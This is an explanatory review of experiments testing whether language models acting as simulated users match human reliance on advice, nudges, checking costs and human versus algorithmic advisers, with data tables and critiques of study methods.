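| Qwen 72B, probabilities | 30.9 | 0.87 | 19.6 |
| Qwen 32B, probabilities | 35.5 | 0.88 | 20.0 |
| Phi-3.5 mini, sampled | 37.8 | 0.55 | 10.3 |
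| Mistral 7B, sampled | 38.3 | 0.61 | 12.4 |
| Qwen 7B, sampled | 42.6 | 0.51 | 12.0 |
| Qwen 7B, probabilities | 43.5 | 0.40 | 9.1 |
| Qwen 0.5B, sampled | 50.1 | – | 4.6 |

Mistral Small's subject-effect error of 8.3 points is more than twice the error expected from repeating the human study. Assuming that the subject doesn't matter gives an error of only 4.6 points, so a developer interested in the gaps between subjects would have done better without a simulated user. Qwen 0.5B has the smallest subject-effect error of any model, but only because it never relied on anything and so showed no gaps.

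That odd result points to a weakness of the test. The human gaps are so small that chance differences between two human studies, at 3.5 points, are nearly as large. The test can detect a simulated user that exaggerates the subject's effect, as Qwen 72B does, but it would have difficulty distinguishing one that reproduces the human gaps from one that ignores the subject.

Getting the direction right is easier, but the evidence for it is thin too. By Wang and Hu's main estimate, only eight of the 30 human gaps are clearly different from zero, and all eight compare maths or algebra with philosophy, religion or law. Qwen 7B got seven of the eight directions right in the probability version, but all eight reflect the same fact, that people relied more on the AI in the mathematical subjects. When Wang and Hu rearranged the five subject labels in every possible way, 12 of the 120 arrangements did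 at least as well.

Qwen 7B's higher reliance in maths also depended on how the researchers asked. In the probability version with strong wording, the model's reliance rate was 37% in maths and under 1% in religion. With sampled decisions, it was 5% in maths and 30% in religion. A developer who used only one procedure would have missed this reversal. Its cause is unclear because the procedures differ in several ways, including the phrases and the answer format.

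Swapping the order of the two options changed the rates by 4 to 8 points on average, depending on the model, and by as much as 25 points for one combination of subject and wording. The average human gap between subjects is 4.6 points, so if a simulated user sees the options in only one order, an apparent difference between subjects could come largely from that order.

A developer might also want to test the small effect of a greeting. When Zhou and colleagues put "I'm happy to help!" before an assistant's answers to geography questions, people relied on the answers about 3 points more often. Wang and Hu tried the same greeting on their four sampled models, and reliance rose by 0, 3, 4 and 9 points. Two of these increases are close to the human figure, but Wang and Hu don't score the models against it because the models and the people answered different questions.

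### The question or the assistant's specialty?

In the human study, the maths assistant answered only maths questions and the law assistant only law questions. People may have relied on the maths assistant more because they expected it to be good at maths, or because they found the questions too hard to answer themselves. We can't tell from the table which explanation is right.

Wang and Hu separated them for three of the models by keeping the question fixed and changing the assistant's stated specialty. Each of the 90 questions appeared with all five specialties, all three kinds of wording and both orders of the options, which makes 2,700 prompts per model. Part of the result for Mistral Small, with strong wording, looks like this:

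| Question | Maths assistant | Religion assistant | Law assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| College maths | 43% | 20% | 31% |
| World religion | 18% | 49% | 31% |
| Law | 29% | 29% | 33% |

Mistral Small relied on the religion assistant for nearly half of the religion questions, but on the maths assistant for fewer than one in five of them. Across all five subjects, a matching specialty raised its reliance by 13.3 points compared with the average of the other four. The increase was 23.7 points for Qwen 72B and 6.9 for Qwen 7B. The specialty made almost no difference when answers were weakly worded, because these models rarely relied on such answers.

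Mistral Small's reliance depended on whether the assistant's specialty fit the question, but averaging over all 90 questions hides this. On average, it relied on the maths assistant and the law assistant almost equally often, with a difference of only 0.4 points. It relied on the maths assistant more often than on the law assistant for maths questions and less often for the others, and the two differences cancelled out.

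No participant in the human study saw a mismatched assistant, so these increases can't be compared with human data. People probably also prefer a religion specialist for a question about religion, which is sensible. Qwen 7B reproduced the human gaps with an error of 9.6 points on the pairings of question and assistant that people faced. Its average rates for the five specialties had an error of only 3.4 points, better than assuming no subject effect, but those averages include pairings that people never faced, such as maths questions put to a religion assistant.

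Reliance also depended strongly on the question. With strong wording, Qwen 7B never relied on an assistant of any specialty for a philosophy question, but it used the maths assistant's answer for 39% of the maths questions. This may be because a model relies less on assistants for questions it can answer, or is confident it can. Wang and Hu had no answer key for the 90 questions, so they could not check whether reliance was lower on questions the model could answer correctly. If it is, a simulated user that can answer more questions than the person it simulates will tend to rely too little on advice.

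### How much the comparison can establish

The human data come from one experiment with 50 people, for which Zhou and colleagues released averages but not individual choices. The averages don't show how consistent each person was, so Wang and Hu's estimate of chance variation treats every decision as independent. For this reason, they don't claim that any difference between people and models is statistically established.

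That caution seems right for the subject effects but excessive for the level. In the worst case, each person always responds the same way to strong wording in a subject, so 50 people provide only 50 independent decisions. A rate of 87% would then have a standard error of about 5 points. Mistral Small, the best of the models on overall level, fell short of people by about 35 points or more in every subject when the wording was strong. A pilot for the human study also included law, and its three rates came within about 2 points of those in the main experiment, which gives some further reassurance.

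Reliance rates in other versions of the game vary more than chance would explain. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of three language pairs and gave them the same choice on hard geography questions. In English they relied on 66% of strongly worded answers, 20 points below the Rel-A.I. average. The rate was 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. A simulated user that relied on 66% of these answers would therefore match one group of English speakers and be 20 points too low for another. Mistral Small's rate of 43% is below all of these.

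The models' task also differed slightly from the people's. Zhou and colleagues did not publish which phrase went with which question, so Wang and Hu had to assign the phrases themselves. This matters most for the subject effects, where a few unusual questions could shift a small gap.

People also played all 90 rounds in one sitting, while the models got each question in a new conversation. In another Rel-A.I. experiment, people relied on moderately worded answers about 5 percentage points more often when the assistant's other answers sounded unsure than when they sounded confident. They judged each phrase against what they had already heard. The models had no earlier phrases to compare with, which could explain part of their weak response to wording.

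Describing different kinds of people in the prompt changed the models' rates but did not reliably make them humanlike. Larger models had mixed effects. In the probability version, the level error fell from 43.5 points for Qwen 7B to 35.5 for Qwen 32B and 30.9 for Qwen 72B, while the subject-effect error rose from 9 points to about 20. These models are fairly old, released in 2024, and the largest ran in a compressed form that may have altered its responses. Wang and Hu tested none of the leading commercial models, and as of early December 2026 nobody appears to have repeated their comparison with newer models.

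The closest evidence on newer models comes from a test without a human comparison. Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, gave seven models 324 scenarios in which the model had to decide when to rely on an unreliable partner, check it or help it. Every action had a stated cost, so the researchers could calculate the best choice exactly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 97% of the scenarios.

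Most of the other models checked too much. Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a check in 29 of 32 scenarios where checking was not worth its cost at the first step, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 26. In one of these scenarios, a check cost 0.30 units and reduced the expected loss by less than 0.05, but every model except Sol bought it.

ImpactBench also uses Claude Sonnet 5 to play its simulated users. If the model checks as often when playing a person, it will look up confident answers that most people would use unchecked. Chu and Huang's results don't show whether it would, because their models acted as themselves and were told the costs explicitly. Running the 90 Rel-A.I. questions on Sonnet 5 would test this with few prompts, since the probability procedure took only 540 per model. That procedure requires access to the model's probabilities, but sampling decisions would work with any model that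 can answer a prompt.

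## Do simulated users follow suggestions and skip checks as people do?

Chu and Huang found that most models paid for checks that weren't worth the price, but didn't compare them with people. Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) made that comparison possible in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* by giving eight language models a game that Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths had designed for people in *Optimal Nudging for Cognitively Bounded Agents* (2023). The game charges players for information. The models followed most kinds of suggestion more often than people did. Their checking varied much more, from almost none to far too much.

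### A game that puts a price on checking

The player chooses one of several baskets, each holding between two and five types of prize. The points for each type are visible and always add up to 30. The number of prizes in each basket is hidden. It ranges from 0 to 10 for each type, with an average of 5. Revealing one of these numbers costs 2 points in most versions. If a prize of type $j$ is worth $p_j$ points, basket $i$ holds $n_{ij}$ of them, and the player reveals $k$ numbers at $c$ points each, then

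$$\text{earnings} = \sum_j p_j n_{ij} - ck$$

The instructions give an example round with five baskets, in which an A prize is worth 23 points and a B prize 7. The player reveals that Basket 2 has 4 A prizes, Basket 4 has 5 A prizes and Basket 3 has 3 B prizes. The player then picks Basket 4, which turns out to hold 4 B prizes as well. The basket is worth 143 points, or 137 after a 6-point deduction for the three checks.

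A basket picked without checking is worth 150 points on average, so these checks didn't help. But if Basket 4 had shown 7 A prizes, its expected value would have risen from 150 to 196, well above the 2 points deducted for the check. Seven B prizes would have raised it only to 164. A good player therefore checks the valuable prizes and stops early. Revealing all 25 numbers in a round with five baskets and five types of prize uses 50 points, while the best possible play beats random choice by only about 34.

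Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths (2020) charge for information in a similar game in their earlier paper, *Optimal nudging*. They explain that each click stands for a step of thinking that researchers normally can't observe, and the fee stands for the effort that step takes.

Cherep and colleagues turned the game into text, with question marks for the hidden numbers, and let the models reveal a number or select a basket by calling a function. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4o and o3-Mini, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models played the same rounds as the human participants, who earned a cent for every 30 points.

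### Following a default

In half the rounds of one experiment, the game offered a default basket before the player had revealed anything. The player could accept it, which ended the round, or decline it and continue as usual. The default was the basket with the most prizes, regardless of their value. For example, if A prizes were worth 23 points and B prizes 7, the default would be a basket with 3 A and 9 B prizes (132 points) rather than one with 6 A and 4 B prizes (166 points).

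When people were offered a default basket, they ended up with it 88% of the time, compared with 51% when they chose without the offer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the offer raised the rate from 33% to 99%. With the offer, GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku reached 100%, and Gemini 1.5 Flash reached 94%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the human rate, at around 90%. The models' rates combine rounds under several prompts, including one with examples of human play.

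Gemini 1.5 Pro's final choices looked human, but its response to being offered a default did not. Unless its prompt included examples of human play, it declined every default at the start, although it could still choose that basket later.

Following the default was good policy on average, as the players' earnings show.

| | Average points, no default offered | Average points, default offered |
|---|---|---|
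| People | 161 | 175 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 147 | 179 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 143 | 180 |
| GPT-4o | 163 | 180 |
| o3-Mini | 159 | 180 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 163 | 178 |

The models that always took the default earned slightly more than people, though the difference could be due to chance. Cherep and colleagues call the models hypersensitive, which is fair in comparison with people, but accepting every default was not a foolish strategy. These models did accept every bad default as well. People accepted fewer defaults at the start, but they accepted good and bad ones about equally often, so they were no better at telling them apart.

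GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4o, o3-Mini and Claude 3 Haiku all averaged exactly 179.54 points when the game offered a default, probably because they always accepted it immediately and never spent points on a check. This is especially striking for GPT-4o Mini, which revealed far too many numbers without a default. The default replaced its search entirely, much as the definition of automation bias describes.

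### Suggestions before and after a choice

Another experiment used a weaker hint, such as "Consider basket 5 - it has 6 B prizes!" An early suggestion appeared at the start of the round and pointed to one of six baskets at random. A late suggestion introduced a sixth basket after the player had picked one of five. Both revealed the suggested basket's largest number for free.

People took early suggestions 37% of the time. Every model took them more often, from 62% for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 64% for GPT-4o to 99% for Claude 3 Haiku. Always taking the suggestion without checking was a poor policy this time, because the suggested basket was random. A player who did so would average about 150 points, the same as choosing blind. People averaged 172 in these rounds, and the models between 137 and 159. Without a suggestion, GPT-4o had earned as much as people, at 171 points, so the early suggestion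 seems to have hurt its play.

When a suggestion came late in a round, people switched to the new basket 34% of the time, and most models switched more often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched 43% of the time, which was not clearly different from the human rate. Gemini 1.5 Flash switched 13% of the time and o3-Mini 15%, so both underused suggestions that they would have followed readily at the start of a round.

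This is a serious failure of effect match. Many researchers expect people to rely less on advice if they have to commit to an answer first, and a developer might use simulated users to test an interface built on that idea. With Gemini 1.5 Flash as the user, moving the suggestion from before the choice to after it would cut acceptance by 49 points, compared with 3 points for people in this game. The late suggestion also added a new option, so timing was not the only difference between early and late rounds, but this was true for both people and models.

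Switching to a worse basket after a late suggestion is the game's closest equivalent to abandoning a right answer for wrong advice. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o Mini and GPT-4o did this often, while the Gemini and Claude models and o3-Mini did it less. A careful player can still make a bad switch, because only one number in the new basket is shown for free, but a player in doubt could spend 2 points to see another.

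An experiment on where players look gives the clearest evidence that people distinguish useful hints from useless ones better than models do. Revealing a number cost 3 points, but in half the rounds the numbers for one type of prize cost only 1 point. People started with a discounted number 81% of the time, more often than most models did. But when the discount applied to a prize that wasn't worth investigating, people chose the discounted number less often than any of the models did. Averaging over all the rounds would make most models look less suggestible than people and would hide the models' tendency to choose useless information when it is discounted.

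The models did reproduce some effects seen in people. In a further experiment, the game revealed six numbers for free. One version chose all six at random, another chose three for being unusually high or low, and a third chose three with a formula designed to help people decide. People averaged 163, 170 and 174 points, respectively. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-Mini also did best with the formula and worst with random numbers, so a developer could have used any of these models to pick the most helpful version.

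### How much the models checked

To compare checking, Cherep and colleagues counted how many numbers each player revealed before choosing a basket. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures how far apart two distributions are. Let $F_H(k)$ be the share of rounds in which people revealed at most $k$ numbers, and $F_M(k)$ the same share for a model. The statistic is the largest gap between the two at any value of $k$:

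$$K = \max_k \left|F_H(k) - F_M(k)\right|$$

$K$ is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. If people reveal at most two numbers in 30% of rounds and a model does so in every round, the gap at two is 70 percentage points, so $K$ is at least 0.7.

In the default experiment, counting only the rounds without a default, $K$ was between 0.71 and 0.76 for the GPT models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o Mini scored similarly for opposite reasons. GPT-3.5 Turbo almost always chose a basket without revealing anything, while the number of cells GPT-4o Mini revealed was often a multiple of five, as if it were opening whole rows or columns. $K$ measures the size of a mismatch but not its direction, so a developer also needs to look at how many cells each model revealed.

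GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 147 points and GPT-4o Mini 143, no better than the 150 expected from random choice. GPT-3.5 Turbo didn't buy enough information, and GPT-4o Mini spent more points on information than it gained from it.

The same model could resemble people in one version of the game but not in another. These are the values of $K$ in rounds without a hint, when the models had only the ordinary instructions.

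| | Default experiment | Suggestion experiment | Discount experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.42 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.39–0.53 | 0.19 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.71–0.76 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

Claude 3 Haiku checked much as people did in the suggestion experiment, where revealing a number deducted 2 points. It revealed very little in the discount experiment, where the usual deduction was 3 points. The larger deduction may explain the difference, but the instructions and the number of prizes also differed. Either way, a developer who validates a simulated user's checking on one task can't assume that it will hold on a similar one.

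A model can also earn about as much as people while checking differently. In the default experiment, o3-Mini averaged 159 points when no default was offered, close to the 161 that people averaged, even though its $K$ was 0.37. A team evaluation that recorded only the final score would miss this difference. Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku tended to open the columns on the left of the table, while people spread their checks evenly. Asking the models to reason step by step before acting had little effect on how much most of them checked.

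The comparison of checking can't show whether a suggestion made players check less, because it leaves out rounds with a hint. The default is an exception, since accepting it at the start meant skipping every check. Checking also differed for people and models, because participants lost a little money and had to click, while the models spent points that existed only in the prompt. Outside the game, checking an assistant's answer takes people time and attention, but a simulated user gives up nothing comparable unless the prompt requires it.

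### Do newer models behave differently?

The eight models are old by late-2026 standards, but newer ones follow defaults too. *AI agents are sensitive to nudges*, published in June 2026, extends the basket game to more recent models. In it, GPT-5 Mini took the default 99% of the time. The paper also reports that more thinking effort can make advanced reasoning models less sensitive to hints.

More reasoning doesn't help against every kind of influence, though. In *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026) had six models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, shop for groceries in a web browser. The models chose between two products in each of six categories. In some runs the shop had already selected one product, and in others it labelled one as having the highest customer satisfaction. Without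 either influence, the models would choose that product half the time.

| | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Product already selected | 92% | 86% |
| Product with highest customer satisfaction | 96% | 98% |

Individual models differed widely from the averages. With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash kept the preselected product 48% of the time, down from 84%, so the default no longer affected its choices. GPT-5.4-mini's rate with the satisfaction label instead rose from 91% to 99%. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that the models responded more strongly than people did in the 2021 experiment whose design they used. These rates don't measure overreliance, because the products were ordinary alternatives, such as two kinds of tomatoes, and keeping the preselected one was not a mistake.

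When models and people chose between the same products, some models were more influenced by persuasive lines than people were, and others less. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, asked 17 models and 30 people to choose between pairs of products in an online shop. Adding a line such as "This product is a best seller!" raised people's chance of choosing a product by 9.9 percentage points on average. The effect was larger for eight models, including GPT-5 at 13.4 points and Claude Sonnet 4 at 37.2. It was smaller for the other nine, and a few barely changed their choices. So for these persuasive lines, only about half the models fit the paper's description of model biases as exceeding human susceptibility on every dimension it measured.

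The newer evidence on checking includes no human comparison, and it shows models checking both too little and too much. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents on sites that steer them toward poor choices. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 50 runs on the hardest tasks, and in every one it bought something from the first of 88 pages of results. The same model made nearly perfect decisions about checking when Chu and Huang stated every cost and probability, so that skill may not carry over to a task where it has to judge for itself when to stop.

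Some small open models have the opposite problem. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gave agents a source of information that kept failing. When the researchers doubled the step limit, agents that knew about the limit answered at the sixteenth step instead of the eighth. They made roughly twice as many calls to the useless source and did no better. A simulated user built on such a model might keep checking until it reached the step limit, so its checking rate would reflect that limit rather than how people behave.

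### A study that reports a match

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, reach a more optimistic conclusion. They studied status quo bias, the tendency to stay with the current option, in 1,100 people who made a decision while talking to a chatbot. In one scenario, participants chose between teaching jobs at College A and College B. Some were told they already worked at College A, some that they worked at College B, and others had no current job. When College A was their current employer, 70% of people chose it, compared with 53% when College B was.

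Pilli and Nallur then asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and their smaller versions to act as these participants. Each simulated participant received one person's age, sex, ethnicity, country and employment status, and the transcript of that person's conversation up to the decision. The decision followed either a simple chat or one full of arithmetic and things to remember. The two kinds of chat and three scenarios made six combinations, and people showed a statistically significant effect in four of them. GPT-4.1 showed a significant effect in the same four when its prompt described it only as a participant, or as a human who should answer naturally.

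This is a much easier standard than matching how often people stay with the current option, or how far their choices shift. Pilli and Nallur report the size of each effect as Cohen's $h$, which compares two proportions on a scale from 0 to about 3.14:

$$h = 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_1} - 2\arcsin\sqrt{p_2}$$

For the college jobs after a simple chat, the value is 0.46 for people and 2.78 for GPT-4.1. A value of 2.78 is equivalent to a gap between 100% and 3%.

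The human figure also seems to have a problem. Comparing the 70% who chose College A when they worked there with the 53% who chose it when they worked at College B gives an $h$ of 0.35. The published value instead fits a comparison of the 70% who stayed at College A with the 47% who stayed at College B. The human figures for the budget scenario fit the same pattern. Comparing the rates of staying with each option mostly measures which option people prefer. People who always stayed put would score 0, even though they would have the most status quo bias possible.

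If Pilli and Nallur calculated GPT-4.1's figure in the same way, the model chose the same college almost every time, whatever its current job, so it showed hardly any status quo bias. If they used the usual comparison, it almost always kept its current job. Neither result resembles people's choices, which shifted by 17 points. The study is therefore weak evidence that simulated users reproduce the bias, and it doesn't contradict the results of the basket game.

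The personal details don't explain the reported match either. When Pilli and Nallur replaced participants' replies with random text, the models predicted individual choices only slightly less well. The models' answers seem to have depended mostly on the scenario and little on who was supposed to be choosing. The researchers also set the models to always give their most likely answer. If the personal details hardly matter, nearly all simulated participants will choose the same option under that setting, which would help explain such extreme effects.

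Neither a newer model nor a stronger prompt fixed the mismatch with people. GPT-5 matched the human pattern of significant effects less well than GPT-4.1 did under both milder prompts. When a third prompt told the models to be "highly susceptible to cognitive biases", GPT-4.1 showed large effects in all six combinations, including the two where people showed none.

### Playing a person or doing a task

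These studies gave the models different jobs, which limits what each can establish about simulated users.

| Study | What the model had to do | People in the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Basket game | Play, using the participants' instructions | Played the same rounds |
| Product pairs | Choose for a user | Saw the same pairs |
| Grocery shop | Shop for a user | Took part in an earlier experiment |
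| Status quo scenarios | Act as a particular participant | Made the same decisions |

Only Pilli and Nallur told the models to play a person. The shopping studies tested models as assistants acting for someone else, and a model that accepts a preselected product for its user may not accept it when playing a shopper. The basket game falls between the two, because its instructions addressed the model as a participant and promised real money but didn't ask it to behave like a human.

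The basket game therefore shows how these models respond to hints and prices without an assigned role. A role could move their rates closer to people's or further away, as descriptions of different people did in Wang and Hu's test. The status quo study did assign a role, but the current job was part of the story and the chatbot never recommended keeping it. None of these experiments had a model play a person who receives an assistant's advice and has to decide whether it is worth checking.

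## Do simulated users weigh human and machine advice as people do?

How closely people follow advice depends partly on whether it comes from an expert, a stranger or a machine. The language models tested so far respond to these sources differently from people, and their preferences have changed between model generations. Most of the experiments did not ask the models to play a person, so the results apply to simulated users only if a model's own bias persists when it plays a role.

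### When people prefer the machine

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments. In one, 361 participants used application data to forecast how well business students had done. Different groups first saw how accurate a statistical model's forecasts were, how accurate their own were, both, or neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus in ten more cases. Across the experiments, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human forecaster.

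Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) asked people how much they would trust an algorithm or a qualified human with various tasks. People trusted algorithms less for tasks that seem subjective, such as recommending music, than for ones that seem objective, such as estimating air traffic.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. They asked 202 participants to guess someone's weight from a photograph, showed them an estimate of 163 pounds as advice, and let them guess again. The average weight on advice was 0.45 when participants were told the estimate came from an algorithm and 0.30 when they were told it came from other participants. The true weight was 164 pounds, so both groups should have moved further toward the advice.

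These findings are compatible because the experiments made different comparisons. Dietvorst's participants turned away from the algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, whereas Logg's participants had seen no such mistakes. Logg and colleagues point out that Dietvorst's control groups, which saw no results, chose the algorithm more often than the human forecaster. People also tend to be overconfident in their own judgment, so someone who prefers their own forecast to an algorithm's may not distrust machines in particular. When Logg's participants chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, their preference for the algorithm weakened.

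The human advisers differed too. In Logg's photograph experiment they were other participants, while Castelo's advisers were pilots, doctors and other professionals. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports nearly equal average weights on advice from a human expert (0.44) and a personal AI (0.41).

To match people, a simulated user therefore has to give an algorithm's advice more weight than a layperson's in some tasks, but lose confidence in the algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. Instructing the simulated user to distrust machines would not produce this pattern.

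### Stated trust and actual bets

In *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026) ran versions of the Castelo and Dietvorst experiments on eight models from 2024. In the first, each model rated from 1 to 100 how much it would trust a human expert and an algorithm with each of 27 tasks. The expert for writing a news article, for example, was a journalist. The prompt gave no information about how well either had performed.

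Every model trusted the experts more on average. These are the gaps that Bo, Mok and Anderson report, in points:

| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT (3.5 Turbo, 4 Turbo) | 8.6 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3 (8B, 70B) | 30.7 | 26.7 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 28.0 | 20.0 |
| Claude 3 (Haiku, Sonnet) | 17.4 | 5.1 |

Five of the eight models favoured the expert in every task, while Castelo's participants did so in 77% of tasks. The models' gaps still tended to be wider for tasks where people's were wider, especially among the larger models.

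In the second experiment, each model saw ten predictions by a human expert, ten by an algorithm, and the actual outcomes. It was then asked to bet $100 on which of the two would get the next case right. One predictor was accurate 90% of the time and the other 50%. The expert was the better predictor in half of the trials and the algorithm in the other half, so a model that counted right answers would have bet on each equally often. Instead, the models bet on the algorithm in about 70% of trials when the predictions were about students' results or reoffending. For heart disease, they bet on the algorithm in 53% of trials and the cardiologist in 35%, and expressed no preference in the rest.

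Bo, Mok and Anderson repeated both experiments in January 2026 with GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 4 Maverick and a smaller model from each family. Their regression coefficients imply roughly these chances of betting on the better predictor in a typical task.

| Models | When the human was better | When the algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, smaller | 31% | 78% |
| 2024, larger | 68% | 97% |
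| 2026 rerun, smaller | 93% | 98% |
| 2026 rerun, larger | 96% | over 99% |

The smaller 2024 models bet on a clearly worse algorithm about two times in three. When the researchers called both predictors algorithms, the models showed no consistent preference, so the bias came from the labels. In the 2026 rerun, the remaining bias toward algorithms was of borderline significance (p = 0.06). The models also no longer stated a preference for human experts. Five of the six showed no significant difference in average ratings, and GPT-5 favoured the algorithm. Bo, Mok and Anderson suggest that newer models may be less suitable for simulating people, who do have biases about algorithms.

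The betting experiment can't show whether a model abandons an algorithm after seeing it err, because the models always saw both track records. The 2024 models leaned in the opposite direction from people who had seen an algorithm fail, but the experiment doesn't measure how far apart they were, because no people faced the same bets. In Dietvorst's task, the algorithm always outperformed the humans, and most participants chose between it and their own forecasts.

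There is good reason not to infer a simulated user's choices from a trust questionnaire. A rating question supplies no evidence about performance, so a model can fall back on common opinions about experts and machines. The bet requires it to compare 20 predictions with their outcomes. The bias shrank as models got better at this comparison, which suggests that the labels mattered most when a model couldn't work out which adviser had the better record. A model could reasonably trust doctors in general and still bet on an algorithm that had done better in the cases shown, but betting on one that had done worse is harder to defend.

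People's ratings and choices can also diverge. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to divide a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Participants who discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 rated their adviser as far more trustworthy (by 0.92 standard deviations) than those who talked to another person did. But average donations were £26 after talking to the chatbot, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no advice, and did not differ significantly. A gap between a simulated user's ratings and choices therefore doesn't by itself show that it behaves unlike people, and a developer has to compare ratings and choices with human data separately.

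### How much weight each adviser gets

Feng, Choudhary and Shrestha (2025), in *Human aversion?*, measured the weight that GPT-4 gave to two advisers. In each round it saw their predictions and how accurate they had been in the previous round, then made a final prediction. The prompt identified the advisers as human or as machine-learning models, or left them unidentified. If they predict $x_1$ and $x_2$ and GPT-4 settles on $f$, the weight on the first adviser is

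$$w_1 = \frac{|x_2 - f|}{|x_1 - f| + |x_2 - f|}$$

With predictions of 40 and 60 and a final answer of 55, the first adviser gets 25% of the weight and the second 75%.

Labeling an adviser as human or machine made little difference to the weight GPT-4 gave its advice. When both advisers were fairly inaccurate, GPT-4 gave a weight of about 61% to an unidentified adviser whose last prediction had been exactly right. Calling the adviser human lowered this by 1.5 percentage points, and calling it a machine-learning model had no clear effect. The regression may understate the effect in pairs with different labels, because the weights of two advisers with the same label always average 50%.

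Feng and colleagues also conclude that GPT-4 penalised human errors more severely than machine errors, the reverse of Dietvorst's finding, but their regression doesn't support this. For each extra unit of error in the previous round, the weight GPT-4 gave the advice fell by 0.29 points for a human adviser and 0.30 for a machine-learning one. GPT-4's trust scores also poorly predicted how much weight it gave the advice. Labelling the adviser as human significantly lowered the weight in this experiment, but not the trust score.

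These weights can't be compared with Logg's 0.45 and 0.30, because Logg's participants revised their own estimates and GPT-4 never made one. The experiment shows how GPT-4 divided weight between advisers, but not how much advice would change a simulated user's estimate.

Calling an adviser an expert had a much larger effect in *Who Do LLMs Trust?* by Bajaj and Tiganj (2026). Four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, answered yes/no questions after reading that a group of friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer. The researchers chose at random whether that answer was right. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer after reading that a group of nine had given it.

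| Questions | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 37% | 16% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39% | 16% |
| Moral judgment | 64% | 39% |

Without advice, the models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong, so advice from other language models misled them only slightly on those questions. Friends had about as much influence as language models. When one human expert and one language model disagreed, 81% to 95% of answer changes were toward the expert's answer, depending on the type of question. When a friend replaced the expert, only 28% to 40% were toward the friend's answer.

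These models favoured experts over machines, and machines over friends when the two disagreed. This partly resembles people, who gave more weight to an algorithm than to other participants in Logg's experiment. But in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, people gave an expert and an AI nearly equal weight, while the models strongly favoured the expert. The 2024 models did the opposite when they saw track records and had to bet, so a simulated user's preference may depend as much on how the experiment presents the advice as on who gives it.

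### Changing a first answer

In the judge-advisor design, a simulated user also has to reconsider its own answer. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) studied how models do this in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*. Google's Gemma 3 12B chose between two latitudes for a city, then saw advice that supposedly came from another language model with a stated accuracy. The researchers left Gemma's first answer visible in half of the conditions and replaced it with "xx" in the rest.

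When the advice contradicted Gemma's first answer, Gemma changed its answer 85% of the time if the first answer was hidden and 39% of the time if it was visible. Showing Gemma its own answer made it more confident in that answer, even without new information. GPT-4o and o1-preview also kept to answers that were visible to them.

Opposing advice, on the other hand, moved Gemma's confidence too far. Suppose the model has confidence $c$ in its first answer and an adviser with accuracy $q$ chooses the other option. An ideal reasoner's new confidence in the first answer would be

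$$c' = \frac{c(1-q)}{c(1-q) + (1-c)q}$$

If $c$ is 80% and $q$ is 70%, confidence should fall to 63%, so the ideal reasoner keeps its answer. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma's shifts in confidence averaged 2.58 times the ideal size. In this example, a shift that large would lower its confidence to 37%, so it would change its answer. Even when the stated accuracy was 50%, no better than chance, Gemma switched more than half the time if its initial confidence was below 77%.

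People, by contrast, usually give advice too little weight. They typically move only about a third of the way toward another person's advice, although Logg and colleagues note that averaging the two estimates would generally be more accurate. When Gemma's first answer was visible, its two biases largely cancelled out, leaving it slightly overconfident in that answer after opposing advice. In an ordinary conversation, which contains the first answer, a model might therefore look like a person who underweights advice, but the same model could become far too easy to persuade if the program removed that answer from the history.

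Gemma's tendency to keep a visible answer also disappeared when the prompt attributed that answer to another model. It then changed the answer 33% of the time, compared with 31% when the answer was hidden. If a simulated user takes over after a real participant's first answer, the model may treat that answer as someone else's and change it more readily than the participant would.

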